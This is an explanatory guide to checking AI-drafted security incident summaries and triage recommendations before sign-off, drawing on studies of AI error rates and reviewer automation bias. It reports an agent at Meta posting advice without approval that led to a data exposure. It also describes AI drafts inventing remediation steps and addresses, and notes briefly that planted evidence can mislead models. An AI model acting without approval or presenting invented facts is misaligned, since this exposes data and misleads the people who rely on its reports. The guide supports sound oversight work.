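# Checking AI-Drafted Incident Summaries and Triage Recommendations Before Sign-Off

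## AI drafts in incident response and what a sign-off means

Incident response is the work of detecting, investigating and stopping harmful events in an organisation's computer systems, and recording what happened. In larger organisations, much of this work is done by a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches networks and machines, sorts alerts from monitoring tools, and acts on those that matter. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, now write some of the summaries of what happened and recommendations for what to do next. An *AI draft* is an AI-written summary or recommendation that a person must accept, change or reject. Once someone accepts it, colleagues treat it as the organisation's own account or decision.

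In March 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that a software engineer at Meta had used an in-house AI agent (a language model that can use tools to act by itself) to analyse a technical question that another employee had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, and an employee who followed it exposed company and user data to engineers who were not authorised to see it. NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* says the exposure lasted about two hours; The Verge's report in the AI Incident Database gives a slightly shorter time, and ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* a slightly longer one. Meta confirmed the incident and rated it "SEV1", its second-highest severity level. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*,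 a spokesperson added that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

The agent did nothing except post its answer. A person with the necessary permissions made the harmful change. Meta's spokesperson, quoted by NDTV, said that a disclaimer identified the reply as a bot's, that the employee knew this, and that the engineer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or doing "other checks". Meta is defending its tool and says little about the unapproved posting, but it is right that a check was missing. The advice concerned an engineering problem, not a security alert, but an AI draft in a SOC reaches live systems in the same way, through a person who judges it good enough to act on.

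### From alert to closing summary

Suppose detection begins with an alert from a sensor on a finance employee's laptop. A script has run, and the laptop has connected to an internet address that no other machine in the company normally contacts. The monitoring system opens a ticket. The ticket, logs, alerts and analysts' notes make up the *incident record*, which anyone can later use to check a draft.

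The next step is triage, in which an analyst decides, usually in minutes, whether the alert deserves more attention. Many alerts do not. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes analysts who spend much of their time confirming that alerts are false and risk overlooking real attacks as a result. An AI system can take over part of this sorting by producing a *triage recommendation*, which is a proposal to close the alert as benign, escalate it, or take a containing action. For the laptop, it might propose closing the alert on the grounds that the script belongs to the IT department's update tool. If the script is actually an intruder's, the proposal is a *wrong benign verdict* (a false negative). Treating a genuine update as an attack is a *wrong malicious verdict* (a false positive).

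If triage doesn't rule out the alert, the analyst investigates which account started the script, what that account did before and after, and whether any other machine contacted the same address. An LLM can read the logs, explain an obscure command and assemble a timeline. The findings determine *containment*, an action that limits an attack, such as isolating the laptop from the network or disabling the employee's account. Many teams keep a *runbook* for this stage, a written procedure for a given kind of incident. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man advises that containment should be reversible and stop ongoing harm first.

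AI systems now draft responses to incidents too. In *SOCpilot*, a 2026 study of LLM assistants in incident response, the model writes a plan of action, and the analyst reads and approves it before any tool runs. The design in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) is more automated. (SIEM and XDR systems collect security data and help staff respond to it.) The model picks an action from a fixed list and supplies its target, such as an address to block, a running process or a file, and ordinary software turns the choice into a command.

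After the attack is over and the systems are back in service, someone writes the *incident summary*, a short account of what happened, what was done, what was affected and where things stand. It is often the only part of the record that people outside the SOC read. Drafting it is an obvious task to give a language model, since the source material is already text.

Practitioners trust AI more at some of these points than at others. Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people who work in SOCs at 17 organisations, 19 of them in Europe and the rest in the United States. All had used LLMs before. Most valued the models for repetitive work such as reports, but a majority rejected them for core security decisions such as detection and incident analysis. Interviewees said that as they delegated more to LLMs, their concern shifted from the false positives common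 in conventional SOC work to missed attacks, which they attributed to people relying too much on the model.

### Reading, approving and verifying

Suppose a draft about the laptop includes the sentence "No other machine contacted the address." An analyst can read the sentence to judge whether it is clear and plausible, and can approve it so that it takes effect, but neither step checks whether it is true. To check that, the analyst has to search the network logs for the address and see which machines contacted it. *Verification* means comparing a draft with evidence that does not come from the draft. A log extract pasted into the draft does not qualify, because the AI system that wrote the draft also chose the extract and may have copied it wrongly or left out an important line.

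*VReAct* (2026), a proposal for building checks into LLM agents, points out that writers on agents apply "verification" to several things, including a model's criticism of its own answer and estimates of its confidence. *VReAct* sets a stricter standard, and two of its conditions also suit human review. The verdict must come from something other than the component that produced the work, and it must be binding, so that the producer cannot treat it as advice and carry on. Asking the model whether it is sure fails the first condition, and a reviewer whose objections the shift lead can ignore fails the second. A *reviewer* here therefore means a person who checks an AI draft and has the authority to reject it.

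A writer in Internal Auditor, a professional magazine, asks the AI tool for its sources and opens them, and personally verifies any number that is going into a report or a decision. The writer also asks the tool which parts of its answer are uncertain and sometimes compares the answers of several tools. These last two habits can show a reviewer where to look, but the reviewer still has to check the evidence, since two tools may misread the same log in the same way.

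A plan can comply with every policy rule and still isolate the wrong laptop, so passing a policy check doesn't establish that the plan is correct. The evaluation in *SOCpilot* (2026) used 200 real incidents and a program that compared the actions in LLM-written plans with the SOC's policy rules. The program removed 466 actions that required approval and did not comply with policy, while keeping the useful steps that also appeared in analysts' own plans. This shows that plans reach the approval stage with steps that break the rules. It doesn't show how many of those steps an attentive analyst would have caught, because the evaluation counted actions in the plans, not analysts' decisions about them.

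*Sign-off* is the recorded act by which a named person takes responsibility for a summary or decision. It should follow verification. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a design guide for systems with AI agents, recommends logging each approval with its time and the reviewer's identity. Such an entry, the usual record of a sign-off, shows who approved and when. It doesn't show whether the reviewer opened any logs first, unless the team also records the checks. AWS also warns that sending every action to a human leads to rubber-stamping. Part of the reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, without enough independent checking.

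The more AI drafts a person has to sign, the harder it is to take responsibility for each one. Gregor Stewart, chief AI officer at the security company SentinelOne, told Fortune (2026) that AI systems can produce so much work to audit that "you can't truly be accountable" for it. Stewart leans towards automated checks as the answer, and his company has a commercial interest in AI. The problem is still real, because a person who signs two hundred summaries in a shift has accepted responsibility for much that they cannot have checked.

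### Who relies on the signature

Suppose the closing summary for the laptop includes the sentence "No data left the device", although, according to the record, nobody examined the outgoing traffic. The analyst signs it. Managers rely on the summary to decide that customers don't need to be told about the incident. A company lawyer repeats the sentence in a letter, and an auditor testing the company's controls counts the case as a success. Two months later, the same address appears in another alert. The responder on duty finds the old summary first and rules out the laptop as the source. None of these people was there on the night of the incident, and few of them will go back to the logs, because they take the signature to mean that someone already has.

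The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, notes that organisations under NIS2 (the European Union's cybersecurity directive) or DORA (its rules on digital resilience in finance) may have to notify authorities when AI-related incidents affect essential services or critical processes. An error in an incident summary can then end up in an official notification, where it is much more awkward to correct than in a ticket.

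A wrong recommendation does damage sooner than a wrong summary. Disabling the wrong account may stop a payroll run, and isolating the wrong server may take down a service that customers use. The safeguards in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* check that the action is on the permitted list, that its target has the right form, and that the finished command contains nothing forbidden. The AI can still choose the wrong action or target, either by mistake or because an attacker has manipulated it. For example, an internet address could pass these checks and still belong to the company's own payment provider.

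Closing an alert changes nothing on the network, but it ends the investigation. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a study of automated checks on agents' commands and file edits, distinguishes a clean failure, in which the action does not take effect and the agent learns of it, from a silent failure, in which the action takes effect with the wrong result and no signal follows. A wrong benign verdict resembles a silent failure because the ticket closes just as it would for a harmless alert, while the intruder stays on the laptop.

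### The verify-before-act rule

*Verify-before-act* is the rule that no one, including senior staff in a hurry, acts on an AI recommendation or issues an AI summary until the checks set for its level of risk are done. It applies as much to a closing report as to an order to isolate a machine. The team sets the checks beforehand, and they can be very short when an attack is under way and the proposed step is easy to undo. *Look Before You Leap* points out that in automated systems, a checker that refuses everything is safe but useless. A rule that demanded every possible check of every draft would have a similar problem.

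The phrase appears to have no agreed origin and is best treated as a working label. Singh (2026), in *Verify-Before-Act Safety Gate for AI Agents*, uses it for a program, not a rule that people follow. Before an AI agent carries out a high-impact action, the program determines whether the agent has confirmed a critical fact or only inferred it, and checks inferred facts against an authoritative source. Singh's motivating example is an agent about to delete a production server that it has mistaken for a laboratory server. Singh reports that the program caught all 41 such harmful actions across five models, with no false alarms. These are Singh's own figures for a small set of cases, and they concern agents, so they are not evidence of how well human reviewers would do. *Look Before You Leap* uses "pre-action verification" for a similar idea.

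Official guidance includes this principle but doesn't use the name. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, by CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia, covers AI in plants and utilities. In its example, as reported by CyberScoop, a model flags an abnormal compressor temperature, and staff should compare the warning with readings taken on the floor before they take corrective action. The compressor's gauge serves the same purpose as the original log in a SOC.

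### How widespread the practice is, and how often it misleads

*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) has the broadest recent figures. SANS, a security training organisation, surveyed 536 security and IT practitioners, and 78% said they use AI in their cybersecurity strategy, up from 50% in 2025. Much of this use is still limited, with 21% of users running pilots and 33% having systems in place that they do not regard as essential. Another 27% describe their use as mature production.

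In the survey, 47% of respondents said they use AI for incident investigation, the most common answer, while 39% use it for automated incident response and 35% for summarising security issues. In a separate question about generative AI, 56% said their teams use it to analyse logs and 40% to write incident reports. The result for investigation seems to conflict with the interviews by Thurner and colleagues, in which most participants thought the models were not capable of incident analysis. This may be because the interviews began earlier and the samples differ, but both results can also be true, since people can use a tool for a task without trusting it to do the task alone. Only 37% of survey respondents were confident in AI making alert triage decisions without human involvement.

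The survey also asked how many times in the past twelve months an AI security tool's guidance had led the team in the wrong direction.

| Times misled in the past 12 months | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Never | 32% |
| 1–5 | 23% |
| 6–10 | 20% |
| 11–20 | 13% |
| More than 20 | 9% |

The remaining few either did not know or did not use AI. So roughly two-thirds had experienced it at least once, and 42% had experienced it six or more times.

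These figures are self-reported, and respondents could count only the mistakes they had noticed, so some of the 32% who answered "never" may have followed an AI system's advice and closed a real attack without finding out. The question also has no denominator, so twenty bad recommendations out of fifty and twenty out of fifty thousand fall in the same band. The sample leans towards adopters. Bromiley states that every respondent's organisation already uses AI or plans to, which is hard to reconcile with the 4% in the same report who have no plans to adopt it. Bromiley works at Prophet Security, a security vendor, and the SANS Institute (2026) lists Microsoft, Google and a dozen other companies as sponsors. Sponsors that sell security products have little reason to want a high count of AI failures, which makes the failure counts a little more credible than the adoption figures.

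A team can measure its reviewers' performance by placing known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, in some drafts. For example, a reviewer might receive 50 drafts, of which 10 contain a seeded error and 40 are correct. If the reviewer rejects or corrects 7 of the 10, the *catch rate*, the share of wrong drafts that reviewers reject or correct, is 70%. If the reviewer also rejects 4 of the 40, the *false alarm rate*, the share of correct drafts wrongly rejected, is 10%. *Calibration* is the match between how much a reviewer doubts an output and how often such outputs are wrong. In an interview for Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, Bromiley argued that people can learn in a classroom how the tools fail and what to verify before acting, but that calibration comes from practice, not lectures.

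## The errors AI drafts contain

Google has tested AI-written incident summaries on its own closed cases. For *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) recruited 18 of the company's security analysts, 12 of whom had at least ten years' experience. The study used 50 incidents from 2022 and 2023, when language models were unlikely to have played any part in the original work. There were ten each of cloud intrusions, coin mining (using someone else's machines to generate cryptocurrency), exposed credentials, malware and phishing. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model of the time, received each ticket's details without the human summary and wrote its own in two or three sentences.

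Fifteen of the analysts then read the tickets and chose between the two summaries, which appeared in random order. They made 211 comparisons, about four per incident, and preferred the human summary in 128 (61%). When explaining their choices, they said the AI summary left out important details in 73 comparisons (35%) and contained factual errors in 89 (42%). They complained about its length or level of detail in 35 and about its readability in only five. In 29 comparisons they found the AI summary easier to read than the human one, so a reviewer can infer very little about a summary's accuracy from how well it reads.

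| Incident type | Human summary preferred | AI summary lacked important details | AI summary had factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud intrusion | 67% | 23% | 51% |
| Coin mining | 49% | 26% | 42% |
| Credential exposure | 60% | 38% | 43% |
| Malware | 79% | 62% | 40% |
| Phishing | 49% | 24% | 34% |
| All | 61% | 35% | 42% |

Malware stands out in the preference for human summaries and in the omissions, and both differences are statistically significant. The differences in factual errors are not, so the table is not a good reason to trust a phishing summary more than a cloud one. The prompt may have caused some of the omissions. It included instructions to avoid technical words and code, but the analysts wanted technical details to judge how serious an infection was. The prompt also included instructions to stick to facts and make no assumptions, but the factual errors still occurred.

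These percentages are shares of comparisons, not of summaries, and they leave out errors that the analysts missed or chose not to mention. They also include any mistaken complaints, because the researchers who sorted the comments had no access to the tickets.

Participants also pointed out errors in human summaries, in nine comparisons (4%). One human summary reported that attackers had compromised a whole Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that run software together) when they had compromised a single virtual machine. Another participant accused a human summary of "hallucinations", apparently believing that an AI had written it. More often, human summaries left things out. In 87 comparisons (41%), participants credited the AI summary with relevant details, many of which the human one lacked, such as the attacker's way in or the accounts the attacker had created. Replacing AI drafts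 with human ones would therefore remove many false statements but add some omissions.

### Kinds of error a reviewer can look for

The analysts' comments, from this comparison and from a later editing task, describe errors that recur in recognisable forms.

| Kind of error | Claim in the AI summary | Analyst's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Invented remediation | The project owner is working to improve security measures | The ticket doesn't mention this, and it is false |
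| Guessed cause | A particular route by which a key leaked | The route is a guess |
| Wrong actor | The support engineer told the user to change their credentials | The security analyst had recommended this to the support engineer |
| Blocked confused with partly executed | The malware never had a chance to run | The first stage ran, and only the second failed |
| Inflated severity | The affected machine itself ran a machine-learning model | The machine was less critical than this implies |
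| Wrong status | The ticket closed because no action was needed | It closed for lack of supporting data |
| Missing impact | Nothing on whether anyone used an exposed key | The human summary noted that there was no evidence of use |
| Wrong name | An identifier, given as the malware's name | The identifier was the codename of the incident |

Some of these errors probably come from the ticket. Analysts write in it as they work, so early guesses and outdated statements remain alongside the final findings. A model that fails to separate them can present a hypothesis as the cause or an old status as the current one. Invented remediation may partly come from the prompt, which asked what "was done or is being done" to resolve the incident and what the next steps were. When the ticket doesn't include this information, the correct answer is that nobody recorded it, but a model can easily produce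 a plausible sentence instead.

Some errors are harder to notice than others. A reader can catch an invented repair by looking for it in the ticket and not finding it. A sentence with the wrong actor is harder to catch, because the support engineer, the user and the change of credentials all appear in the ticket, and the draft is wrong only about who made the change. An omitted impact is harder still, because the draft has no sentence about it to check.

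These errors also differ in the harm they do. Invented remediation, or a false claim that malware was blocked, makes an incident look more finished than it is, so a manager may call off work that still needs doing. Inflated severity can lead to work that isn't needed. A wrong status can do either. "No action was needed" and "we could not find enough data" both describe a closed ticket, but only the first implies that someone established the user was safe.

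One draft can contain several errors at once. A participant found that a single summary described contractors as employees, claimed that the team had identified one of the two affected users when it had identified neither, and gave the wrong reason for closing the case. Having found one mistake, a reviewer has no grounds for trusting the remaining sentences. (How to search a draft for such errors is a matter for the checking procedure.)

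### What human editing improved

Kramer and colleagues next asked 15 analysts to summarize incidents they had not yet seen, half from a blank page and half by editing an AI draft. The analysts edited 75 drafts and reported correcting factual errors at least "a little" in 44 (59%) and adding details in 54 (72%). The 59% is higher than the 42% from the first experiment, perhaps because editing forces closer reading than choosing between two texts, or because the extra errors were too small to mention as a reason for a preference.

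The median edit changed 27% of the draft's text, while a quarter of the drafts changed by less than 1%. In the study's example, the draft described an intrusion into a cloud project that led to the affected machine being shut down and deleted. The draft was fluent and sounded complete, but the editor narrowed the reported compromise from the project to one virtual machine, named the malware running on it, and explained that the attacker had most likely got in through a weak administrator password. A reader of the unedited version would have learned almost nothing about how to prevent a repeat.

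Editing an AI draft took 250 seconds on average, compared with 310 for writing from scratch. The difference isn't statistically significant, and both times include getting to know an unfamiliar case, which an analyst who had just worked on it wouldn't need to do. Participants found editing easier than writing from scratch for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%. Of the 13 who completed a follow-up survey, five thought they wrote better summaries with AI, five thought they did better alone, and three saw no difference. One said that an accurate draft "works like a charm", but that a draft with made-up content took longer than writing from scratch because it needed fact-checking.

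Two other analysts then compared the edited drafts with the summaries that colleagues had written at the time of the incidents. They preferred the edited draft in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%) and the original in 17 (11%), and rated the two about equal in the other 17. This is the study's most favourable result for AI drafting, but it doesn't show whether the edited drafts were accurate enough to sign. The study didn't count the errors that survived editing, and the analysts could prefer a summary because it was fuller and better organised even if it contained a false sentence that the editor had missed.

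It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the AI. The original writers may have been in a hurry during a live incident, while the editors had a closed ticket, a quiet task and a list of what makes a good summary. A second person's careful attention might have produced much of the gain without an AI draft. The two judges didn't see the summaries that participants in the same experiment wrote from a blank page, which would have been the natural comparison.

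### How accurate newer models are

Google ran the study between July and December 2024, so its error rates are now out of date. Most newer evaluations require models to find the facts in raw evidence, whereas Google's model only had to report facts already in the ticket. The newer scores therefore can't be compared with the 42%, but they are directly relevant to drafts for which an AI system also did the investigating.

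*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 25 incidents, using 229 questions at the level of a junior analyst. A typical question asks whether the network traffic contains evidence of a port scan (an attacker's search for open services) and, if so, which address it came from. Gemini 1.5 Pro, from the same generation as the model in Google's study, correctly answered an average of 42% of the questions in each incident. Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached 82% and GPT-5 81%. The incidents come from public training sites, so the models might have seen the solutions. GPT-5 also correctly answered 17 of 20 questions on exercises published after its training data ended, but that set was small and mostly easy.

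Even at an average accuracy of 82%, most investigations contained a mistake. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 incidents, and GPT-5 in 5. This is mostly because each incident had about nine questions. If each answer had an independent 82% chance of being right, all nine would be right only about 17% of the time. Claude did better than 17% because its mistakes tended to occur together. The most common reason for failure in both models was an earlier wrong answer on which later answers depended. For example, a model that fails to extract a malicious file from the traffic can't answer later questions about that file.

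The way models fail has also changed. GPT-4o gave up on 26% of the questions and answered another 19% wrongly, while GPT-5 gave up on fewer than 1% and answered 15% wrongly. Most of the improvement came from questions that GPT-4o had abandoned, and confident wrong answers fell by only about a fifth. A reviewer therefore has fewer failures to catch, but those that remain are harder to notice because nearly all are wrong answers rather than visible gaps.

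Some tasks remain hard. On the most difficult memory analysis, which reconstructs what a computer was doing from a copy of its working memory, Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly answered a third of the questions and GPT-5 about a quarter. Both scored 42% on the hardest malware file. Each of these figures comes from a single incident. The results grouped by the attacker's aim are firmer. The two models correctly answered at least 90% of questions about reconnaissance but only 71% and 67% of those about how the attacker first got in, so guessed causes are still a problem.

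AI seems to sort alerts much more reliably when it is given the evidence than when it has to find it. GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly in one set and 34 of 35 in another when it received the relevant network traffic with the alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) found that when agents had to search for the evidence themselves, five common designs each missed at least 40.4% of attack alerts.

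### Errors that persist in 2026

More recent models still often leave things out. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SecRespond*, gave 23 models the disks of ten hacked machines, along with alerts from a security product, and asked for incident reports and a repair plan. Only 30–40% of the attackers' actions had triggered alerts, and the others had left only changes on the disk. Models generally found what the alerts pointed to and often missed the rest. They scored 75% on average for finding malicious files, processes and addresses, but 59% for finding persistence mechanisms, which let an attacker back in after a restart or a clean-up. A report can therefore be accurate in every sentence and still omit a persistence mechanism.

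All 23 models scored lower on planning repairs than on detection, mainly because their plans were incomplete. A typical plan included stopping the malicious process and deleting the file, but not changing the leaked passwords, blocking the outgoing connection or confirming that the business service still worked. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 79% on detection and 66% on planning, and no model gave a complete answer for any machine. Opus 4.7 was also one of the three language models that did the grading, so its lead deserves some caution. It refused to work on one of the ten machines, and its averages cover the other nine.

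AI drafts also still overstate severity. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, gave five leading models system logs from 51 attack and benign scenarios. The models were good at detecting stolen data, but elsewhere they often reported ordinary activity as an attack, apparently because they treated unusual names and large volumes of activity as signs of one. When the attack was real, their explanations were fairly accurate and seldom included spurious details. A well-argued explanation is therefore poor evidence that an attack took place.

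How much a draft invents depends a good deal on the design of the drafting system. *DeepFaith* (2026) reports tests in which the available evidence supported 68% of the claims in incident reports by an ordinary language model, and 92% when the system tied the model's writing to a structured set of findings. The ordinary model also left events out of its timelines or put them in the wrong order. The structured findings came from automated detection, however, so a claim can match them and still be false. Text that an attacker plants in the evidence can also mislead the model, much as corrupted tool outputs led models to wrong verdicts in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026).

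Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an AI assistant for a university SOC and compared its drafts for 108 real tickets with the reports analysts filed. In one case, the alert concerned a computer that had contacted a harmless address-lookup service. The alert's reference links included a page about data-stealing malware that uses such services, and the draft reported that malware as if it were on the computer, even though the same draft noted that the computer's records contained no matching activity. In another case, the draft listed a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The address fitted the pattern the alert described, and nothing distinguished it from a genuine finding. The analyst learned that the address was invented only by asking where it had come from.

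Only one invention, an address, came to light in the 108 tickets, but this can't be treated as an error rate because the study measured how much of each draft the analysts reused, not whether the drafts were right. The analysts had chosen which tickets to give the assistant, and in 35 cases they filed its text word for word. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts could not independently judge the assistant's accuracy because they had read its reasoning.

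The drafts also had more ordinary gaps. In 12 tickets, the assistant's searches returned nothing, and the analyst had to add the device, the user or the content of the traffic by hand. In others, the missing fact was not in any system the assistant could search. The assistant labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those 26 involved the same tunnelling service, which makes a private machine reachable from the internet. The analysts knew this was ordinary at a university where students run their own equipment, although it might be a sign of an intruder at a company.

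## Why reviewers approve wrong drafts

Some approvals of wrong drafts come from carelessness, but many come from automation bias, the habit of too readily trusting a machine's advice or assuming all is well when it flags nothing. This bias can lead a reviewer to follow wrong advice, which is called an error of commission. An example is isolating a healthy server because an AI recommendation wrongly listed it as compromised. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which the reviewer misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a reviewer might sign a summary that leaves out a second infected laptop because nothing in the text prompted a search for one. Accepting a wrong benign verdict combines features of both errors, because the reviewer follows wrong advice and then has no reason to keep looking.

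Reviewing an AI answer can also fail at different steps. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people use AI advice, distinguishes scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification and reliance (letting the answer affect a decision). Someone can doubt an answer and not check it, or check it and miss the mistake. Nearly all the studies in the review measured reliance and few measured the earlier steps, so researchers know much more about how often people accept wrong answers than about where their checking broke down.

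### Microsoft's trial of a phishing agent

The most direct evidence from security work is a Microsoft study, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which tested the company's product for sorting emails that employees report as suspicious. The agent labels each email as malicious or not and writes a short justification. The participants were 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft. Of these, 58 had more than three years' experience and 44 had less than one.

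Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The 52 in the control group received their emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. The 56 in the "Aware" group saw the agent's verdicts and could open its justifications, and their queue began with the emails it had labelled malicious. The 59 in the "Blind" group had the same order but saw no verdicts and did not know that AI had arranged the queue.

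The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them to be malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to seed errors. To produce a wrong benign verdict, Bono took a malicious email, reversed the agent's verdict and attached a justification the agent had written for a similar but harmless email. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 received the justification for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Nothing in the borrowed text obviously conflicted with the email.

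Each queue held 25 emails, five malicious and 20 harmless. The agent gave the wrong verdict on one of each. Analysts could examine each email's text, links, attachments and screenshots, but could not change an answer once they had given it. Their pay depended on speed and accuracy, with four points for each malicious email they identified and one for each harmless one. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign verdicts were correct, which matched the queue exactly.

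| Email | Analyst's answer | Aware | Control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent correct | Malicious (right) | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Harmless, agent correct | Harmless (right) | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Harmless, agent's verdict malicious | Malicious (wrong) | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Malicious, agent's verdict benign | Harmless (wrong) | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

The control group's column shows how often analysts made the same judgement without seeing a verdict. Analysts who saw a wrong benign verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for control analysts judging the same kind of email. A rough calculation from these percentages puts the true difference between 12 and 46 points. When the verdict was wrongly malicious, the Aware group called the harmless email malicious 54% of the time, compared with 48% for the control group, and the difference was not statistically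 significant. Because the control group made this mistake almost as often, most of the Aware group's mistakes on these emails probably had little to do with the agent.

In the paper's abstract, Bono claims that analysts were not prone to "rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". He bases this on the first and third rows, where the Aware group was not significantly more likely to agree with the agent, and on the 53% more time that this group spent on malicious emails. In the discussion, Bono drops the word "malicious" and writes that analysts do not simply rubber-stamp the agent's verdicts, which the second and fourth rows contradict. When the agent called an email benign, analysts agreed with it much more often than the control group's answers would predict, whether it was right or wrong. Bono acknowledges this lower diligence and treats it as a reason to stop sending benign verdicts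 to analysts at all.

Even the narrower claim is less certain than it sounds. Each analyst saw only one wrong malicious verdict, and with just over 50 analysts in each group, the trial could easily have missed a difference of ten or fifteen points. The extra time is also hard to interpret because the Aware group saw nearly all its malicious emails at the start of the queue, when people tend to work more slowly. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a different task in which participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three items and 48 on each of the rest.

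The order of the queue complicates the main result too. The Aware group differed from the control group both in seeing verdicts and in having a sorted queue. Its wrong benign verdict always came after the first five emails, among 19 harmless ones, when analysts may already have stopped expecting attacks. The Blind group had the same order without the verdicts, so its results could show how much of the difference came from sorting, but the paper gives no miss rates for that group. The control group also called 35% of the correctly labelled harmless emails malicious, and some of its success in catching attacks came from being more suspicious of everything. (Signal-detection analysis, which belongs with the measurement of reviewers, can separate suspicion from skill.)

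Microsoft was testing its own product, which already closes the emails it classifies as harmless without showing them to an analyst. Evidence that analysts add little when they review those emails therefore supports Microsoft's design. This may make the unflattering result less credible than such results normally are when a company tests its own product.

### What practitioners blame

In an August 2026 study, Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners and asked them to rate five risks of using LLMs: hallucinations, bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and over-reliance. Over-reliance was rated highest in almost all the interviews, above hallucinations. A few practitioners admitted that they did not always verify a model's output.

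Most blamed human factors more than the technology. They mentioned inexperience, habit, growing trust, time pressure, exhaustion and the persuasiveness of a well-argued wrong answer. Some also thought analysts feel less personally accountable when they share a decision with an AI system.

These are opinions, and the interviewers supplied the list of risks, which may have made some seem more pressing. At least one proposed cause has uncertain support. Participants thought analysts with little expertise trusted the tools more, but in the Microsoft trial, analysts with less than a year's experience found 8–9 percentage points more of the malicious emails. Bono suggests that junior analysts do more phishing triage in their daily work, so familiarity with the task may matter more than years in the profession.

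### Workload and the cost of saying no

The evidence that workload matters is older than language models. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that automation bias gets worse as people have more to keep in mind, whether they have one task or several. An analyst handling three incidents at once has less attention left to notice that a draft doesn't match the log.

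Rejecting a draft also usually takes more work than approving it. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this difference on 2,784 online participants, who checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The participants believed an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them by hand. All participants had to mark wrong figures as incorrect, and half also had to enter the right ones.

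Participants who had to supply a correction when they rejected a figure accepted more of the wrong figures. They also wrongly rejected fewer of the right ones, and their overall accuracy was no lower. The effect was small, but it matters in a SOC because approving a bad draft and questioning a good one seldom have equally serious consequences. Rejecting a draft in a SOC also takes more work than typing a number. Approving a benign verdict may take a single click, while rejecting it can mean reopening the investigation, explaining the decision and waking a colleague.

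Beck and colleagues offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, and it had no clear effect on their performance. A larger bonus might have had one, but participants also did not know how to recognise some of the errors.

In the Microsoft trial, the scoring rewarded agreement with the agent. Each harmless email was worth one point, so the Aware group gained about four points per queue from its higher accuracy on the 19 correct benign verdicts, and lost only about 1.2 points on average from its lower accuracy on the single wrong one. An analyst who relied on the agent could expect a higher score while missing far more of the attacks the agent had mislabelled. A team that mainly rewards analysts for closing tickets quickly gives them a similar reason to agree, even though a missed intrusion can do an organisation much more harm than four misjudged newsletters.

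### Rare errors

A reviewer who finds no mistakes in a long run of drafts has little reason to expect one in the next. For example, an analyst who carefully checked the verdict on each of the 93 emails in Microsoft's original sample would have found nothing wrong. A SOC manager interviewed by Thurner and colleagues described how people see that the model works, skip one review because it is easier, and then skip another, until the model is making more of the decisions and nobody has noticed the change.

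This is plausible, but the experimental evidence is indirect. The Microsoft trial did not vary the error rate, so it can't show whether analysts would have been more careful if Bono had told them that only 70% of benign verdicts were correct. The closest test is the emissions experiment, where the first three figures were either all right or all wrong. Beck and colleagues expected this to affect how carefully people checked the remaining seven, but it made no clear difference.

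That result comes from one short session with people new to the system, so it can't show how months of correct drafts affect a reviewer who uses the same tool every day. But it suggests a team shouldn't count on one embarrassing mistake to make its reviewers more careful.

Reviewers' views of AI may also affect how well they check its work. Participants who had expressed favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more wrong figures than sceptical participants. The sceptics wrongly rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall. Fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey. The same scepticism could also have reduced accuracy in a task with fewer errors.

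### Fluent text and a verdict already seen

Google's test of incident summaries showed that AI drafts can read well whether or not they are accurate. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that readers may therefore become suspicious only when they see a flaw in the text.

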